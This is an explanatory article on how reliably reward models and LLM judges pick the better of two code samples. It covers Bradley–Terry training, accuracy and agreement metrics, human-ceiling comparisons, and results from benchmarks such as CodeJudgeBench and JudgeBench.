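# How reliable reward models and LLM judges are at comparing code

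## How reward models and LLM judges compare two pieces of code

Reward models and LLM judges are automated systems that decide which of two responses to a task is better. Here the responses are pieces of code, written by language models in most of the research. A reward model gives each response a number, and the response with the higher number wins. An LLM judge is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, prompted to state in words which response is better or what score a response deserves. Often neither runs the code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures LLM judges on programming problems, calls this execution-free judging. Its appeal is that nobody has to build and maintain an environment that can run thousands of candidate programs.

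One small example will do for most of what follows. The task is to write a function that returns the k-th largest distinct value in a list, or None (Python's marker for "no value") if the list has too few distinct values. Response A looks like this:

```python
def kth_largest(values, k):
    """Return the k-th largest distinct value, or None."""
    # Put the values in order, largest first
    ordered = sorted(values, reverse=True)
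    # The list may be too short
    if k > len(ordered):
        return None
    # Positions count from zero, so step back by one
    return ordered[k - 1]
```

Response B has three lines and no comments:

```python
def kth_largest(v, k):
    s = sorted(set(v), reverse=True)
    return s[k-1] if k <= len(s) else None
```

A is wrong, though it looks more careful than B. It sorts the list without removing duplicates, so on [5, 5, 3] with k = 2 it returns the second 5. B first converts the list to a set, which removes the duplicate, and correctly returns 3.

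A preference pair is a task with two responses, one marked as better. The better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". *RewardBench* (2024), an early public benchmark for reward models from the research institute Ai2, stores each example as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and counts a win when the reward model scores the chosen response higher. The mark showing which response is better, called the gold label, must come from a source other than the judge. It can come from tests, human votes, or the history of a codebase, where each edit leaves an old and a new version of the same file.

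### What the verdicts are for

Reward models began as a training tool. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to preference pairs, then adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Both methods need many pairs, and human annotators are expensive. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now contain synthetic preferences, where a strong language model rates other models' outputs and its ratings determine which response counts as chosen. If that model picks A in the example, the next model is trained towards code that doesn't account for duplicates.

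Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to select an answer without changing any model. In best-of-N, a model generates N responses to one prompt and the one that the judge ranks highest is kept. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a single query, often use related techniques. If a model writes five solutions to the k-th largest task, four like A and one like B, the user receives the correct answer only if the judge ranks B above all four of the others. Jiang and colleagues score best-of-N this way. They sampled five solutions per problem and counted a success only when the judge preferred a correct solution to every incorrect one.

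Leaderboards rank whole models by adding up many such comparisons. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where users type a coding request, receive answers from two anonymous models, run both programs and vote. Its ranking covers ten models and uses 4,731 votes, which took five months to collect. That is slow when new models appear every few weeks, so the team built a second leaderboard, AutoCodeArena, which replaces the human voters with an LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each of 600 prompts, the judge compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4.1, and picks the winner based on the code and the results of running it. The team left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the ranking in case it favoured its own answers.

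### How a reward model gets its numbers

A reward model is usually built from an ordinary language model. Developers add one small layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of a word) into a single number, r. The preference pairs used for training don't include target values for r. They record only which response was chosen and which was rejected, so training has to find values of r that rank the chosen response higher.

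The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

Suppose a half-trained reward model, whose scores rise with the number of comments, gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. By the formula, A beats B with probability sigmoid(0.8) = 0.69, which leaves 0.31 for B. But the gold label marks B as chosen. The training penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen response, here −ln 0.31 = 1.17. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, which raises r(B) relative to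 r(A). After many such pairs, the scores might be 0.2 for A and 1.7 for B. B's probability is then sigmoid(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss has fallen to 0.20.

The size of the gradient on the gap between the scores equals the probability that the model still gives to the response labeled worse, which is 0.69 at the start and 0.18 at the end. Pairs that the model orders against their labels therefore influence training much more than pairs it already orders as labeled. This is efficient when the labels are right, but it also gives a wrong label a strong influence when the model had ordered the pair correctly.

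Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. As Lambert points out, adding 10 to both does not change the probability, so a score of 1.7 on its own does not mean the code is good. The loss also does not relate the scores for one task to those for another.

The formula also doesn't define "better", so the reward model learns what it means entirely from the pairs. AceCodeRM, one of the reward models Jiang and colleagues tested, learned from 89,000 pairs of good and bad code. For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) gathered more than 350,000 pairs in which the chosen code is better on one of five qualities: functional correctness, speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability. Their reward models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, take a description of the desired qualities along with the code, so one model can score the same program under different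 criteria.

Zhuo and colleagues' human leaderboard uses the same equation, but r is the strength of a whole model instead of a single response. Fitting the equation finds the strengths that best explain which models beat which others.

### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

An LLM judge needs no training on preference pairs, though some developers fine-tune models for the job. It works from a prompt that contains the task, the code and instructions for judging. Lambert reprints a widely copied prompt from 2023, written for general chat. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the responses, and give a short explanation before ending with a fixed symbol for A, B or a tie. Prompts for code tend to be more specific. In *CriterAlign* (2026), a system for predicting which code people prefer, the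 judge works through a list of criteria and decides which solution better satisfies each one. It must also classify each criterion under correctness, efficiency, explainability or maintainability, and cite evidence from the code or its output.

In pairwise judging, the model receives both responses together. In pointwise judging, it receives one response at a time and gives each a score, commonly from 1 to 5, and the higher score wins. Pointwise judging can produce many ties. When Jiang and colleagues had ten models score pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution this way, between 37% and 60% of the pairs tied. They attributed this to the lack of a direct comparison, because two programs that differ in one small step look equally plausible when nothing draws attention to that step. A reward model also scores responses one at a time, but its scores are not limited to five values, so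 exact ties are rare.

Pairwise judging also has drawbacks. Ten candidates need ten pointwise scores, but comparing every candidate with every other takes 45 pairwise verdicts. A knockout tournament needs only nine, but a single bad verdict can eliminate the best program. Paul and colleagues note that models which compare two responses directly can give inconsistent and intransitive results. For example, they can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which leaves no top candidate. A pairwise verdict can also change when the two responses swap places, which cannot happen when each response is scored separately.

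Many recent judges are thinking models, which are language models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This lets them try an idea, check it and go back. It matters more for code than it might for an essay, because the model can work through an input step by step. For example, it can sort [5, 5, 3], take the second item and compare it with what the task asked for. The pairwise prompt that Jiang and colleagues gave to general-purpose models similarly instructs the judge to write its own solution first and use it as a reference. A judge that solves the k-th largest task correctly will have removed the duplicates somewhere, so it is then easy to notice that A doesn't.

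### Why not just run the tests?

The example pair doesn't seem to need a reward model or an LLM judge. A unit test is a short program that calls a function with a known input and checks the output, and a single unit test on [5, 5, 3] can tell A from B in well under a second. Most developers of code-writing models do rely on tests where good ones exist. Paul and colleagues describe test execution as the dominant source of rewards in training these models, but they also list many cases where it fails.

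Often there are no tests. Developers can ask a language model to write some, but Paul and colleagues find that such methods often rely on circular consensus, treating code as correct when generated programs and tests agree. In the k-th largest task, for example, if three of four generated solutions forget about duplicates, a majority vote wrongly sets the expected output for [5, 5, 3] to 5, and B fails.

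A lot of code also cannot run by itself. The example function needs only Python, but most real code calls other files, libraries or services. In languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, the compiler works on a whole module at a time, so an isolated fragment will not compile. A judge that only reads code can still give a verdict in these cases, though the verdict may not be reliable.

Some qualities of code also don't affect whether it passes its tests. Ordinary unit tests don't measure whether the next programmer will understand a function. They can measure speed in principle, but timings are noisy unless the machine is tightly controlled. *SWE-RM* (2025), which trains a reward model for software agents (language models that edit a codebase over many steps), raises a related problem with using tests as a training signal. Two attempts that both pass, or both fail, get the same reward even if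 they differ greatly in quality. A reward model can still rank one above the other.

### Three meanings of "better"

With the example pair it is possible to be exact about what a gold label might stand for. Under one meaning, the better response is the one that passes the tests. This sounds objective, and it is, but only relative to a particular set of tests:

| List | k | A returns | B returns | Correct answer |
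|---|---|---|---|---|
| [9, 4, 7] | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| [4] | 3 | None | None | None |
| [5, 5, 3] | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| [5, 5] | 2 | 5 | None | None |

Both responses would pass a test suite that contained only the first two rows. Those rows cover an ordinary case and the "too few values" case, and a busy programmer could easily stop there. A would then count as correct code, and a judge that rejected it would count as mistaken. One legal input that breaks a program proves the program wrong even when the official tests miss the fault, but failing to find such an input does not prove it right. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) builds this asymmetry into a method in which the judge writes and runs its own tests.

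Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's review of flaws in coding benchmarks found that tests taken from pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) can be too narrow, because they were written to check one specific change rather than to accept any valid solution. If the tests for the k-th largest task also called a helper function from the original author's code, B would fail them even though it does everything the task asks.

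"Better" can also mean the response that a developer picks. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) took its gold labels from programmers choosing which of two suggested completions to insert into their open file, users voting on two chat answers, and programmers choosing between two edits of a passage they had highlighted. None of these choices depends on a test. A developer who skims the example pair may well pick A, because its comments make it look thorough and its fault only shows on a list with repeats. Another, working in a file of terse helper functions, may pick B because it matches them, without checking how it handles duplicates. In one of the paper's cases, the developer chose the edit with more comments and less protection against unexpected input, while the LLM judge chose the other.

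Votes also depend on how much the voter can find out about the programs. On Zhuo and colleagues' website, people can run and alter both programs before voting, and a user who tried [5, 5, 3] would probably reject A at once. Voters choose from four options (A better, B better, tie, both bad) and can also vote on aspects such as correctness, efficiency and maintainability, so a person can prefer A overall and still mark B as more efficient.

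The remaining meaning is a ranking of responses on one named quality alone. A is arguably more readable, though some Python programmers would find B's three lines clearer than A's nine. Which is faster depends on the input. If a list of a million numbers contains only a hundred different values, B sorts a hundred items and A sorts a million. If no value repeats, building a set doesn't shorten B's sort, and A may be slightly faster. The label "more efficient" therefore depends on an unstated choice of test data, just as "correct" does.

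These meanings can give the same pair opposite labels in a training set. If seven of ten developers choose A after reading the two responses without running them, a reward model that fits those votes exactly will have sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7, which puts A ahead by ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points. If the labels come instead from a test suite that includes [5, 5, 3], B is the chosen response every time, so training with the same formula raises B's score above A's and keeps widening the gap for as long as it continues. An LLM judge that picks B agrees with the tests but with only three of the ten developers.

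## How accuracy and agreement are counted

A judge's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the response that the gold label marks as better. Benchmarks differ on whether the judge may call a tie and on how to score a verdict that changes with the order of the responses. The same set of verdicts can score 55% or 69% depending on these choices. When the gold labels come from people, even a perfect judge would score below 100%, because people disagree.

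### Guessing and ties

A judge that must choose A or B gets half the pairs right by guessing. If it can also answer "tie" and guesses all three answers equally often, it gets a third right. A score of 60% is therefore 10 points above guessing without a tie option and 27 points above it with one, so the two scores are not directly comparable. BigCodeReward, the benchmark that Zhuo and colleagues built from their users' votes, has a tie option. A judge can also score above a third by always giving the same answer, since one that always answers "A" scores 45% if 45% of the gold labels are "A".

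*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports how often GPT-4 and human experts agreed on pairs of chat answers, both with and without ties. They agreed on 66% of all 1,343 votes, and on 85% of the 859 votes where neither chose a tie. On the other 484 votes, they could agree only if both chose a tie, and the percentages imply that this happened about a third of the time. GPT-4 and the experts mostly picked the same winner when both picked one, but they often disagreed about which pairs were ties.

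### Judging each pair in both orders

In the k-th largest example, a pairwise judge may pick B when B comes first but the faulty A when A comes first. To catch this, researchers often show the judge each pair twice, once in each order. Let c be the share of pairs that the judge gets right both times, w the share it gets wrong both times, and i the share where its choice changes with the order. With no ties, c + w + i = 1.

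Averaged accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, counting the two orders of each pair separately. If the judge picks the same position in both orders, the pair is flipped, and one verdict is right and the other wrong because the better response is in that position only once. Strict accuracy is the share of all pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. Consistent accuracy leaves out flipped pairs and is the share of the remaining pairs that the judge gets right.

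averaged accuracy = c + i/2

strict accuracy = c

consistent accuracy = c / (c + w)

A judge with c = 0.55, w = 0.25 and i = 0.20 has an averaged accuracy of 0.55 + 0.20 / 2 = 65%, a strict accuracy of 55%, and a consistent accuracy of 0.55 / 0.80 = 68.75%. Averaged accuracy counts each flipped pair as half correct, so it lies between the other two whenever the judge is right more often than wrong on the pairs where its verdict stays the same.

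All three rules are in use. Jiang and colleagues average over the two orders, and Mittal and colleagues report consistent accuracy alongside an overall figure. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, apply the strict rule to 350 pairs from general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, except that they count a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. They also publish flip rates for some judges, so all three figures can be calculated for the Skywork critic, a 70-billion-parameter LLM judge that never calls ties. It got 201 pairs right in both orders and 85 wrong in both, and it changed its choice with the order on the other 64.

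| Judge | c | w | i | Averaged | Strict | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 55% | 25% | 20% | 65% | 55% | 68.75% |
| Skywork critic, 70B | 57.4% | 24.3% | 18.3% | 66.6% | 57.4% | 70.3% |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 64.3% | 35.7% | 0% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Tosses a coin for every verdict | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first response | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% | no value |

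The reward model in the third row scores each response alone, so swapping the responses cannot change its verdict, and its accuracy is the same under every rule. It beats the critic by 7 points under the strict rule but trails it by 2 under the averaged rule. Tan and colleagues conclude from strict scores that reward models generally do better than LLM judges, but for these two models at least, the ranking depends on the rule.

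The strict rule also changes the score expected from guessing. The coin-tossing judge is right both times on only a quarter of the pairs, so it scores 25%. Tan and colleagues nevertheless compare their scores with 50%, and describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simple prompt as no better than guessing. That baseline suits a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps the same answer. GPT-4o's score is about twice what a judge would get by guessing afresh each time.

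A judge that always picks the first response ignores the code. Its averaged accuracy is 50%, which correctly places it at chance but doesn't distinguish it from a judge that reads both programs and can't tell them apart. Its strict accuracy is 0%. Its consistent accuracy is undefined, because the judge never picks the same program in both orders and no pairs remain to count.

In a real example from Tan and colleagues, Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, picked the first response in 624 of 700 verdicts when given a simple prompt. It got only 26 of the 350 pairs right in both orders, a strict score of 7.4%. If the other 76 verdicts all went to the second response, its averaged accuracy was between 47% and 54% and its consistent accuracy between 34% and 100%, depending on how many pairs it got wrong in both orders.

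Consistent accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the pairs it covers. One judge that Mittal and colleagues tested on chat answers about code had a consistent accuracy of 63.8% and an overall accuracy of 19.0%. If the overall figure counts flips and unusable answers as wrong, the consistent accuracy covers only about 30% of the pairs.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports the flip rate i as a measure in its own right, called Intra-Pair Instability, and notes that it mixes a preference for one position with randomness. The last two rows of the table show the difficulty. A coin toss has no position preference but still produces flips on half the pairs. Showing the judge the same order twice would help to separate preference from randomness, since a judge with a fixed preference for the first position would give the same answer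 both times.

Pointwise judges score each program separately, so their verdicts don't flip when the order of the pair is swapped, but they can give both programs the same score. Evaluators therefore also have to choose how to count ties. A judge that gets 45% of pairs right, gets 15% wrong and ties on 40% has an accuracy of 45% if ties count as wrong, 65% if each tie counts as half right, and 75% if ties are excluded.

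### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa puts agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two sets of answers would match if each were shuffled at random. It is 50% when the gold labels mark the first response as better in half the pairs. Agreement of 70% then gives κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.4, which means the judge achieved 40% of the possible improvement over chance.

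The correction matters more when one label dominates. If two judges each answer "pass" 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items, and 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do research tasks, provides a full count for two current judges, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen, that marked the same 9,874 checklist items:

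| | Qwen: pass | Qwen: fail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: pass | 8,043 | 67 |
| DeepSeek: fail | 648 | 1,116 |

DeepSeek and Qwen agree on 9,159 items, or 92.8%. But DeepSeek passes 82% of items and Qwen 88%, so chance alone would produce 74% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.72. Most of the agreement comes from items that both judges pass. Qwen passes 648 of the 1,764 items that DeepSeek fails, more than a third, so someone using the two judges to find faulty work would get quite different lists.

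### Small samples

Each of these percentages comes from a limited number of pairs. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n pairs is √(a(1 − a)/n), and the 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction. At 60% accuracy on 500 pairs, the margin is about 4 points. On the 42 coding pairs in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, a score near 50% has a margin of about 15 points, and a single pair changes the score by 2.4 points.

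Human baselines often use even fewer examples, since people's time is expensive. Mittal and colleagues asked a panel of annotators to predict which code completion a developer had chosen, and the panel's majority vote was right on 25 of 30 examples. That is 83.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 93% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). A judge that scores 65% could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 28 percentage points less accurate than the panel.

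### The human ceiling

Suppose most developers would prefer one response in each pair, and each voter picks that response with probability q. If a perfect judge always picks the majority's choice, the probability that it agrees with a single vote on a pair is also q. This is the human ceiling, the highest agreement any judge could reach.

The ceiling on a judge's agreement with single votes is higher than the rate at which voters agree with each other. Suppose each voter independently matches the majority view with probability q. Two voters agree if both match the majority view or both depart from it, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². At q = 0.8, two voters agree 68% of the time, while a perfect judge, which always picks the majority view, matches a single vote 80% of the time. A judge that agrees with voters 72% of the time is therefore above the rate of agreement between voters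 but still well below the 80% ceiling.

The same reasoning can recover how often the judge matches the majority view, p, from its accuracy a on single votes. The judge agrees with a voter if both match the majority view or both miss it:

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

p = (a + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

At q = 0.8, an accuracy of 65% on single votes means p = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%. An accuracy of 68%, the rate at which two voters agree, means p = 80%, the same as q. For any q above one half, a judge that agrees with voters as often as they agree with each other is as good as one typical voter, but not necessarily at the ceiling.

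*SLR-Eval* (2026) is close to that situation. Its judges decide whether an AI agent's review of a software design meets each item on a list of criteria, so it doesn't compare pairs of programs. Two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of 852 decisions (κ = 0.75). A single verdict from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time on average (κ = 0.74). The formulas above give a q of about 94.5% and almost the same value for p.

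The formula for p assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the voters' departures from the majority, which may not hold. If the comments in response A of the k-th largest example mislead both the judge and some voters, they will agree because they made the same mistake, and the formula will overestimate p. At q = 0.8, a covariance of 0.03 between their errors adds 10 points to the estimate. The estimate also becomes more sensitive to errors in a when people are close to evenly split. At q = 0.6, an error of one point in a shifts p by five points.

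It also assumes that q is the same for every pair. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on half the pairs and q is 0.6 on the other half. A perfect judge still matches 80% of single votes, but two voters now agree 76% of the time. Calculating the ceiling from that 76% with a single q would give 86% instead of 80%.

Zheng and colleagues provide a partial check. Leaving out ties, their human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, which implies q = 89%. Individual experts agreed with the majority of the experts' votes 90% of the time, which the paper treats as the upper bound for a judge. GPT-4 agreed with single votes 85% of the time, which implies p = 94%, yet its measured agreement with the majority was also only 85%. One likely reason is that the 1,343 votes covered 821 comparisons, an average of fewer than two each, so the measured majority was almost as noisy as a single vote.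 Shared mistakes between GPT-4 and the experts would also make the true p lower than 94%, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

### Do judges beat people where people disagree?

Zheng and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4's 85% was higher than the 81% agreement among humans. Results like this have encouraged the idea that LLM judges match or exceed human evaluators, especially on items that people dispute. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested that idea on software tasks. Their data are ratings of single items, not choices between two programs, and only one of the three sets concerns the quality of code itself:

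- 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, each with three ratings for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency.
- 400 commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a codebase), which six volunteers rated on how well they say what changed and why.
- 124 pieces of Java code, which nine computer science students rated for readability.

For each set, He and colleagues used the LLM judge that had done best in the original study: GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles several raters and penalizes small disagreements on a rating scale less than large ones. Again, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

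The usual method compares the judge with the median of the human ratings, but compares people with each other. This favours the judge, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than one person's rating. In the voting example with q = 0.8, people match each other 68% of the time, so a judge that matches the majority 75% of the time would seem to beat them. But a single voter matches the majority 80% of the time. The matched baseline used by He and colleagues removes the judge's advantage by holding out each rater in turn and comparing that person's ratings with the median of the others.

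The table gives agreement over all items for five of their nine comparisons. The last three columns are for frontier models that He and colleagues ran with the original prompts.

| Rating | Humans with each other | Held-out human | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary adequacy, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Summary adequacy, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
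| Commit message: what | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message: why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The original judge beats the first column on two of these rows, the "why" of commit messages and readability. It does not beat the second column on any row, or in any of the four comparisons not shown. Its shortfall against the second column on readability could be due to chance.

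He and colleagues then sorted the items by how much the raters agreed. On the 200 commit messages with the most disagreement about the "why", GPT-4 scored 0.63, while agreement between people was only 0.40. Against the matched baseline, a held-out human who scored 0.57, GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. On the most disputed code summaries, however, GPT-4-turbo still led the matched baseline, scoring between 0.41 and 0.45 on content adequacy while the held-out human scored close to zero.

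The remaining lead can come from the way researchers select disputed items. Suppose someone collects all the pairs on which two voters disagree. The two voters' agreement on those pairs is 0% by construction. A third voter of the same ability must side with one of them on each pair, so the third voter agrees with each of them half the time on average. The third voter looks much better than the other two only because their votes alone decided which pairs were collected. An LLM judge scored on disputed items is in the same position as the third voter.

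He and colleagues used two controls for this. For the commit messages, they split the six raters into two groups of three, used one group to find the disputed items and the other to measure agreement, and averaged over all 20 possible splits. This reduced GPT-4's lead on the "why" to 0.03. When they compared GPT-4 with individual raters instead of a median, it still had a small, significant lead of 0.07.

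The summaries had too few raters to split, so He and colleagues had one rater act as the judge and used the other two to determine which summaries were disputed. The human judge led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two raters, had a smaller apparent lead of 0.26 on Java and 0.30 on Python.

Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each scored below the held-out human over all items in every comparison, and none beat the original judge in more than four of the nine. On the "why" of commit messages, all three did worse than GPT-4. On the conciseness of Java summaries, GPT-5.5 scored −0.01, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4-turbo. The prompts may be part of the reason, since the original researchers chose them for how well they worked with older models. Still, a model that is better at writing code is evidently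 not always better at reproducing people's ratings of it.

He and colleagues also tested two systems that combine several judgements from GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. On readability, these scored 0.52 and 0.46, not significantly different from the held-out human's 0.40. But one of them, SE-Jury, scored −0.04 on the "why" of commit messages.

For cases that need a single score, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). For each item, let C be the average distance between two people's ratings, D the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's, and R the average distance between a person's rating and that of a random scorer, which draws ratings at their overall frequency. Then

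HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C), with w = R − C, or 0 if that is negative.

The weights make clear-cut items count most. If three people rate an item 5, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale, and all ratings are equally common overall, then C = 0, R = 2 and the weight is 2. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 give a weight of 0.67. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 are further apart than random ratings would be, so the item drops out. A judge that rates both of the first two items 4 has an HCA of 0.60.

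By this measure, GPT-4 scores 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.76 on the "why" of commit messages. All three frontier models score below 0, worse than random scoring, on the conciseness of Java summaries. One multi-judge system reaches 1.13 on readability, but people disagree so much about readability that the human and random reference levels are nearly the same, so these scores can't be used to rank the systems.

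An HCA of 1 means that the judge agrees with individual raters as often as they agree with each other, which is 68% of the time in the voting example. Despite the metric's name, a judge can score above 1. The perfect judge in that example matches 80% of single votes, so with many voters per pair and evenly balanced votes, its HCA would be (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.68 − 0.50) = 1.67.

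## Telling correct code from incorrect code

Correctness is the easiest quality of code to label objectively, because researchers can run programs against tests. They run two programs against the same tests, hide the results, and ask a judge which program works. On Jiang and colleagues' CodeJudgeBench, the best judge as of July 2025 picked the working program 82% of the time, while many others did little better than guessing. The best models of 2026 score above 90% on newer benchmarks, but there they judge one program at a time instead of comparing two.

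### Two benchmarks that became too easy

RewardBench took its code pairs from HumanEvalPack, which builds on 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. HumanEvalPack has solutions to these problems in six programming languages, along with a copy of each solution that has a bug added by hand, such as a changed operator or a missing step. This gave 984 pairs, with the working solution as the chosen response and the buggy copy as the rejected one. In the k-th largest example, changing `k <= len(s)` in response B to `k < len(s)` would be such a bug, because the function would then wrongly return None whenever k equals the number of distinct values.

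A judge that sees both programs can find the fault by looking at the few characters that differ. Reward models score each program alone, so they can't make that comparison, but the pairs became too easy for them as well. Paul and colleagues included HumanEvalPack in their larger benchmark and found it too saturated to indicate how well a reward model scores code.

The 42 coding pairs in Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench were harder, because a language model wrote both programs as solutions to a contest problem and the failing one contained the model's own mistake. In 2024, under their strict rule, GPT-4o got 25 of the 42 pairs right with the better of two prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 27, and o1-preview, an early thinking model, got 36. By July 2025, Jiang and colleagues had reported near-perfect accuracy on JudgeBench for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

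### CodeJudgeBench

Jiang and colleagues wanted pairs that would still separate strong judges. They started from 1,055 problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection that its maintainers keep extending with new contest problems so that models are less likely to have met the answers in training. The candidates came from strong models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such models make subtle mistakes, so a failing program can look much like a working one. The 5,352 pairs cover three tasks:

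- Code generation, 2,103 pairs. The judge reads a problem and two programs. One program passed every LiveCodeBench test for the problem, and the other failed at least one.
- Code repair, 2,409 pairs. The judge also reads a faulty program with its error message, and chooses between two attempts to fix it. Passing every test again decides the gold label.
- Test generation, 840 pairs. The candidates here are tests, each made of an input and the output that a correct program should return. For the k-th largest task, a good test might expect 4 from [4, 1] with k = 1, and a bad one might expect 5 from [5, 5, 3] with k = 2. The gold label comes from comparing each expected output with the stored answer.

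For each problem, Jiang and colleagues drew one good and one bad candidate at random. They dropped problems on which all the candidates were good or all were bad, so the pairs come from problems the coding model solved only some of the time. Judges had to choose one candidate from each pair, and the scores are averaged accuracies, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Generation | Repair | Test generation | Average |
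|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 75.9% | 81.4% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3% | 70.9% | 65.7% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
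| AceCodeRM-32B | 57.8% | 51.5% | 56.6% | 55.3% |

These are nine of the 26 judges. The average weights the three tasks equally, although test generation makes up only 16% of the pairs. Weighting every pair equally would raise Qwen3-8B's average to 68.7% and barely change Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Thinking models lead by a wide margin. Qwen3-8B, a thinking model, beats Self-Taught-70B by nine points, even though Self-Taught-70B is about nine times larger and Meta trained it specifically to judge. Training a thinking model to judge didn't help either. RM-R1-32B, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 that was then trained as a judge, averages 62.6%, five points below the distilled model. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the data used to train judges contains too little code and too much data on general human preferences.

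AceCodeRM's result is the most surprising, because its developers trained it specifically to tell good code from bad. The smaller 7-billion-parameter version gets only 37% of the easy repair pairs right, well below chance, but it scores 82.5% on the functional-correctness part of Paul and colleagues' benchmark. About half of the pairs in that part come from one dataset of buggy and fixed contest submissions by human programmers, and others come from bug fixes in public GitHub projects. A reward model's score on "correctness" can evidently vary widely with the kind of mistake it has to detect.

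In their own benchmark, Paul and colleagues also found that most reward models did clearly worse on GitHub fixes than on contest code, and that most could not tell a program that passes many of its tests from one that passes them all. Their largest Themis model scored 94.3% on functional correctness overall, ahead of 88.8% for a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia reward model. They trained Themis on the same kinds of data that the benchmark uses, though the GitHub part came from different repositories and dates. Nobody has reported a Themis score on CodeJudgeBench's subtler pairs.

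### Why scores on the "hard" pairs fall below 50%

Jiang and colleagues also sort the pairs into easy, medium and hard, based on how many of a group of top-performing judges got each one right rather than on the problems' difficulty ratings. The hard pairs are the ones that strong judges got wrong. On the hard generation pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 62%, QwQ-32B 49% and the distilled 32B version of DeepSeek R1 37%. Because of how the pairs were chosen, these scores don't show that many judges do worse than chance when the code gets difficult.

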